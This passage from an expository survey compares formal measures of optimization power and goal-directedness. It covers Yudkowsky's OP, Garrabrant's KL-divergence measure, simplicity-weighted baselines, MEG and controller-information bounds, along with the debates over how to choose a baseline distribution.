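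Strict monotonicity is also open to doubt. A commenter compared two ways to pursue the goal of maximizing income, working a menial job and robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, it must score higher, even though the robbery seems harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. That choice is defensible, but it means the score doesn't measure difficulty, which Legg had found missing from OP in 2008.

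### Garrabrant's smallest disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity instead. It starts from how much an action disturbs the default, regardless of anyone's goals, and credits only the least disturbance that would have done at least as well. The 2023 post measures disturbance by KL divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

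OP(a) = the smallest D(p‖p′) among distributions p′ with expected utility at least as high as a's

where D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/p′(x)]

An action that changes the world drastically for a small gain therefore gets a low score, because a smaller change would have achieved as much. If the action makes things worse, the post's measure subtracts the smallest disturbance needed to return to the default's expected utility.

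Suppose there are two outcomes and the action raises the chance of the good one from 1/4 to 1/2. Averaged OP gives half of 2 bits, or 1 bit, while Garrabrant's measure gives about 0.19 bits. Because KL divergence isn't symmetric, swapping p and p′ changes the latter to about 0.21. If the action leaves the chance at 1/4, averaged OP still gives 0.5 bits, while Garrabrant's measure gives 0.

The order of the two distributions matters much more near certainty. In the post's order, raising the good outcome's chance from 1/4 to 99% scores about 4.2 bits, and raising it to 100% gives an infinite score. With the order swapped, the first change scores about 1.9 bits and the second exactly 2, which is also Yudkowsky's score for a certain good outcome. The swapped version seems the more natural successor to OP, though the post doesn't discuss it.

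Because Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear, single outcomes cannot be given scores that average to the score of an action. It resembles Shannon entropy without the information content of individual events. Yudkowsky's bits add over a series of independent actions, but the follow-up left open how scores should combine in that case and called this the most interesting direction for further work.

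By 2023 Altair had moved away from utilities. In his view, optimization only requires a system's state to move up an ordering, while an agent needs utilities to choose between uncertain prospects. *Optimisation Measures* lists his position as one reason its whole project might be misguided. It also suggests that utility functions may already be the right measure, and that a search based on analogy with Shannon's work may need a concrete use to guide it.

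All the measures that the two posts build around p take the default distribution as given. They provide no way to find it or to settle Armstrong's question about which worlds without the system correspond to worlds with it. The table shows how much their values change when only the default changes. In every row, the good outcome is worth 1, the bad outcome is worth 0, and the action gives the good outcome a probability of 1/2.

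| Default chance of the good outcome | Averaged OP | Garrabrant's measure | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 5 bits | 0.99 bits | 16.0 |
| 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

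## The argument over where the baseline comes from, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, several researchers have tried to derive a baseline from something that depends less on the observer, or to manage without one.

### Weighting by simplicity

A 2020 definition of goal-directed intelligence applies Yudkowsky's formula to policies, the rules that determine what an agent does in each situation. It weights each policy by 2^−K, so simpler policies count more. K is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

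A policy's score is the length of the shortest program that achieves at least as much expected utility, minus the bits needed to describe the goal and minus a penalty for assuming that the agent has unusual beliefs about its environment. If we fix the goal and the beliefs, the two subtracted terms are constant, and the program's length is essentially OP on a simplicity-weighted baseline. A program of L bits adds 2^−L to the weight of the policies that do at least as well, so OP cannot exceed L. OP is close to L if that program supplies most of the weight.

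This baseline handles several of the early counterexamples. The instruction "print 0" is equally short for a ten-digit and a twenty-digit printer, so the score no longer doubles when the number of digits doubles. Goetz's program, which sets every coordinate to zero, scores only a few bits more with 200 coordinates than with 100.

Subtracting the length of the goal serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's Minimum Message Length test. A contrived goal that rewards doing exactly what a policy does takes about as long to describe as the policy itself, so the score is close to zero. The subtraction also matters when comparing agents with different goals. If a goal takes 500 bits to specify, a program that pursues it may have to contain those 500 bits, and they should not raise its score by themselves.

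The main advantage of simplicity weights is that they limit how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose that two baselines, p and q, never differ by more than a factor of 2^c on any outcome. If we add up the weights of all outcomes at least as good as x, the two totals also differ by no more than a factor of 2^c. Taking logarithms gives:

|OP under p − OP under q| ≤ c

Simplicity weights meet this condition because a general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another once it has an interpreter. If the interpreter in each direction takes at most c bits, changing the language changes every K by at most c. It also changes every weight by at most a factor of 2^c, assuming we don't rescale the weights to add up to 1. The change may raise one process's score by c and lower another's by c, so two scores keep their order if they differ by more than 2c. With interpreters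 of 1,000 bits, scores of 5,000 and 1,000 keep their order in either language, but scores of 40 and 20 might not.

Someone still has to choose the language, which corresponds to the "simple" reference machine in the 2008 suggestion of a Solomonoff prior. An observer could design one with a very short command for any favoured policy, and c would then have to be large enough to cover the definition of that command. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) examines whether there are grounds for preferring some of the acceptable languages to others. The choice makes no difference if no computable policy can match a given policy, because that policy's score is then infinite in every language.

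Program length also ignores running time, so exhaustive search looks simple. A second version of the 2020 definition therefore counts memory and the logarithm of running time too. A brute-force search through all strings of n bits takes about 2^n steps, so it adds about as much to the total as storing an n-bit answer. This partly answers Tyler's complaint about resources, but somebody has to choose how much weight to give time and memory relative to program length.

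Sampling from a simplicity-weighted baseline may already be quite a good way to optimize. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that the extreme solutions to a problem are, under certain circumstances, more likely to be simple. They also suggest that trying candidates according to algorithmic probability, which favours simple ones, may be an effective way to search. Where they are right, OP on this baseline measures how much a process improves on a fairly effective search method rather than on blind chance.

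### Systems that converge

Under Alex Flint's definition, also from 2020, a system is optimizing if it tends to move from many possible starting states to a few target states, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. A marble in a bowl qualifies, and so does a building site where scattered materials end up as a house. Flint doesn't start from an improbable outcome. He considers the system as a whole, so he avoids Armstrong's difficulty of having to imagine the world without the optimizer.

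"Many" and "few" do not always need a measure. If every target state is also a possible starting state, but some starting states are not targets, then the target set is smaller in an obvious sense. But this condition is weak, because a system that avoids only one of a billion states would meet it. To say that the target set is *much* smaller, we have to compare sizes, and the result depends on which quantity we measure, as it did for the workshop's cubes. If a marble can start anywhere in a round, shallow bowl and always ends up within half the bowl's radius of the centre, its range shrinks by 1 bit in distance but by 2 bits in area. "Tends to" also requires some idea of which starting states and disturbances are likely.

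Physics does single out one measure. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C points out that classical mechanics preserves volume in phase space, the space of possible positions and momenta of a system's particles. But by this measure, the world as a whole never moves from many exact states to few, because different starting states always lead to different end states. The marble settles only because friction passes its energy to the bowl and the air as heat, and we see convergence because we follow the marble and ignore the heat. So even if physics supplies the measure, an observer still has to decide which part of the world to follow and in how much detail.

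### The robot and the tacos

In the comments on mattmacdermott's May 2023 post, Garrett Baker objected to using a prior at all. If optimization is measured by surprise, he argued, then learning how an agent works should make its outputs less optimized. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to say that it isn't an optimizer.

One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's prior assumes there is no optimizer. Someone who knows about the optimizer is no longer surprised by what happens, but can still ask how surprising it would have been under that prior. Baker objected that this was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which would be a poor start for atomic theory. The commenter answered that OP only measures optimization, as length measures objects, and that optimization itself is a system's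 state moving up an ordering.

Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner thinks the room would have a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores log₂ 2048 = 11 bits for tidying it. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't change this score. The score would rise if the owner became surer that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, reaching 20 bits if the chance of it being tidy were 1/2^20.

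This answers Baker's original objection, since the baseline describes what would happen without the robot, not what the owner expects to happen with it. But another commenter took Baker to be making a deeper point, that the world goes only one way and the untidy room would not be a real possibility to someone who knew everything. The robot's defender replied that this would count against every use of counterfactuals, and offered to do without imagined worlds. The defender proposed setting up a messy room and recording what happens with the robot in it, then setting it up the same way and recording what happens without the robot.

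The experiment is a good way to find out whether the robot makes a difference, but it doesn't produce the 11 bits by itself. A single run without the robot shows only whether the room ends up tidy. To be 95% confident that the chance of a tidy room is below 1/2048, we would need about 6,100 runs in a row that end untidily. If every run started with each particle in the same place, the room might never end up tidy, and the score would be infinite. So the runs have to vary. In some of them, for example, a flatmate might come home and clean up. Whoever designs the experiment decides how often that happens, and that frequency is part of the baseline.

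The most sustained criticism in the thread compared two buttons, one that gives you the best possible world and one that gives you a taco. The first scores far more bits, yet both are equally easy to press. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a count of all possible states misses much of what makes the task difficult. The critic granted that a baseline that makes tacos less likely in the desert would help, but asked how we know that they are less likely there. In the critic's view, finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because it amounts to knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

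This seems right if OP is supposed to measure difficulty. Removing the person doesn't give the baseline we want, since a taco is unlikely to end up in an absent person's hand in either place. A better baseline is how often a typical person in the same spot would get one. If the chance is 1/4 in Berkeley and 1/1024 in the desert, the scores are 2 and 10 bits. But to estimate those chances, we have to know how hard it is for a typical person to get a taco.

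Another commenter thought that every measure needs a counterfactual prior, even if the prior is hidden. Altair's introductory *Draft* also accepts that the score is relative to "what you care about measuring against". His example is a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. The baseline could spread the samples evenly over the whole region of space containing both planets, or include only the outcomes that release the same amount of energy as the rocket's fuel, or only the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The more we assume about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is. This position is coherent, but it means two people who report different scores for the rocket may have measured different things.

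### Forgetting the agent

In December 2023 another critic used an example of Yudkowsky's to ask how anyone could construct the baseline. In it, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. A natural baseline has the friend turn at random at each junction, but Yudkowsky expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns, because he believes the friend knows the way.

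To get the random driver, he has to forget that the friend is competent but keep all his other beliefs, such as the layout of the roads. People can often do this easily, but the critic suspected that a general procedure would need an "agency detector" to decide what to forget. In that case, one could use OP to check a guess that something is an agent, but not to find the agent in the first place.

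The critic's alternative relies on endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about a coin if, on learning that he gives heads a probability of p, she adopts p herself:

P_Alice(heads | Bob's probability of heads is p) = p

She would do this if Bob had looked at the coin and she had not. The same idea applies to choices. Suppose Alice imagines choosing from Bob's options to achieve some goal. If learning what Bob chose would always lead her to choose the same thing, she regards him as an agent pursuing that goal. She can use her actual beliefs, including everything she knows about Bob.

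Endorsement is yes or no, but OP comes in degrees, so the critic proposed comparing agents in pairs. Alice ranks Carol above Bob if she would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after learning Carol's. This was meant to put agents in order, but a commenter found a counterexample. Alice wants to guess a hidden coin toss. Zoe and Yan both see the coin, but Zoe gets it wrong 1% of the time and Yan 25%. Xi knows nothing about the coin but signals whenever Zoe is wrong. Alice ranks Zoe above Yan and Yan above Xi, but she doesn't rank Zoe above Xi, because when Xi signals, she guesses the opposite of what Zoe says.

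Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's measure, arguing that someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds a grid of suburban houses realises at once that something has been optimizing the landscape, and that OP captures this surprise well. Similarly, we can judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. The commenter called optimization "only meaningful relative to some other expectation" and suggested taking Flint's approach as a model, by comparing a system's path with the average over all its possible paths. The critic replied that Flint makes no such comparison. The critic agreed that people can mentally remove an agent, but doubted that this could be done mathematically without some way of detecting agents.

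The same commenter objected that children are clearly agents, although adults do nearly everything better and would seldom defer to them. The critic answered that children still surprise adults in pursuing their own goals, and that if this isn't enough, we can judge them from the viewpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. The second answer brings back much of the original problem. Endorsement doesn't require anyone to delete the agent, but the result depends on whose beliefs we use, and here we choose weaker beliefs so that the child will count as an agent.

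### Random choices and blind controllers

Another way to avoid deleting the agent is to replace its choices with random ones. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Its baseline is the uniformly random policy, which gives every available action the same probability.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it, and moves towards it 80% of the time. For each level of success, they find the policy that is as random as possible while still reaching that level. They then choose the one that best predicts the mouse and ask how much better it does than the random baseline. With n available actions, a single decision scores:

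MEG = average of log₂ [probability the goal-based model gives the action taken / (1/n)]

Here the best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the mouse scores about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away would also score 1 bit, because that is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Changing the zero or unit of the utility function does not change the score.

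MEG deals with two earlier complaints about OP. OP considers only how probable the result is by chance, which is half of a Bayesian comparison, while MEG compares how well two explicit hypotheses predict the behaviour. MEG also gives a score of 1 bit to someone who reliably chooses the better of two buttons, whether that button delivers a taco or a perfect world. But MEG doesn't measure how much the choice changes the world, which OP was meant to do.

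In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, wind and a goal square, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the goal fell as a result, because more policies would do well at it. This agrees with Yudkowsky's idea that hitting a bigger target is weaker evidence of aim.

But the number of available actions depends on how we describe them. Suppose we divide "away from the cheese" into three directions, which the mouse takes equally often when it doesn't go for the cheese. The random baseline then moves towards the cheese a quarter of the time instead of half, and the mouse's score rises from 0.28 to about 0.96 bits, although it gets the cheese as often as before. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables, including how finely they are divided, can affect the result. They treat MEG as a measure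 of the evidence of goals that a given set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals.

Work on control theory suggests comparing an agent with one that acts blindly. Alfred Harwood has written about a 2004 paper in which Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd compared controllers that can observe a system with controllers that can't. They proved that the extra entropy a controller can remove, beyond the most any blind controller could, is at most the information its actions carry about the system's starting state.

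Suppose a switch is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the result any more certain, but one that sees the switch can always make it end at 1. This removes 1 bit of entropy, so the controller's actions must carry at least 1 bit of information about where the switch started. If the controller can instead force the switch to 1, as in Yudkowsky's example, a blind one does equally well. Both cases score 1 bit of OP, but only the first requires the controller to observe the switch.

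Entropy does not depend on goals, which can make the blind baseline too strong. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and success means going out dressed for the weather. Someone who always stays at home always fails, which removes all the entropy without looking outside. No observer can remove more, so the theorem implies nothing about a person who goes out and is nearly always dressed correctly.

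A 2026 extension deals with this by using KL divergence to measure how far the results are from a chosen goal, and by comparing a policy with the best one that has only limited information. Its bound includes a correction term. In the weather example, someone who goes out without checking dresses correctly half the time, while someone who dresses correctly on 99% of days must have at least about 0.92 bits of information about the rain. Neither theorem requires a comparison with a world without the controller, but the observer has to list the controller's possible actions and, in the newer version, decide what information the comparison policy may use.

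### Optimization as a fall in complexity

In the 2023 thread, a commenter, apparently Altair, suggested a measure that would not depend on anyone's expectations. Perhaps a system is objectively being optimized when the Kolmogorov complexity of its state falls. An ice cube, for example, has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water. He was still working through the mathematics. Altair's *Draft* on inferring minimizers, already open to readers by then, begins with the easier case of orderings that have a lowest element, such as whole numbers ranked by distance from zero, but stops before reaching a result.

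Daniel C develops a similar idea from work with Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, in which the entropy of a state is essentially the length of the shortest program that generates a description of it. The argument that this entropy is objective uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules and has to store what it learns about them. The more free memory the demon has, the more sorting it can do, and this shouldn't depend on what an outsider believes about its memory. The demon can free memory by compressing its record only if a shorter program can reproduce it. For example, if the demon has filled 100 bits with a pattern that a 20-bit program can reproduce, it can free about 80 bits.

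An agent can also use information it already has to lower another system's entropy. Suppose its memory contains an exact copy of a random five-bit string stored in the other system. The two strings together have 5 bits of entropy, because the second adds nothing new. The agent can use its copy to reset the other string to 00000. The other system's entropy falls from 5 bits to 0, and the agent's stays at 5. The total doesn't change, so the agent doesn't have to release any heat.

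This is a good case for treating the *capacity* to optimize as a physical property, but it doesn't give Yudkowsky's measure an objective baseline. A fall in complexity doesn't indicate whether the result was wanted. Someone who shuffles a deck of cards or generates a secure password is trying to reach a complex state, so they would get a negative score for succeeding.

Complexity is also not fully objective, because it depends on the choice of programming language, as the 2020 definition does. A state of complexity K has a simplicity weight of 2^−K, so its surprisal on a simplicity-weighted baseline is −log₂(2^−K) = K. Daniel C notes an argument that the difference between languages is small for any realistic pair of computers. The description of the state also depends on how finely we divide the world into states.

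Although the two measures use the same weights, they can give very different results. Suppose a process turns a state with a complexity of 1,000 bits into one that a 20-bit program can generate. The complexity has fallen by 980 bits, which suggests a lot of optimization. But on the simplicity-weighted baseline, the final state has a weight of 2^−20, so its OP can't be more than 20 bits, however highly anyone ranks it.
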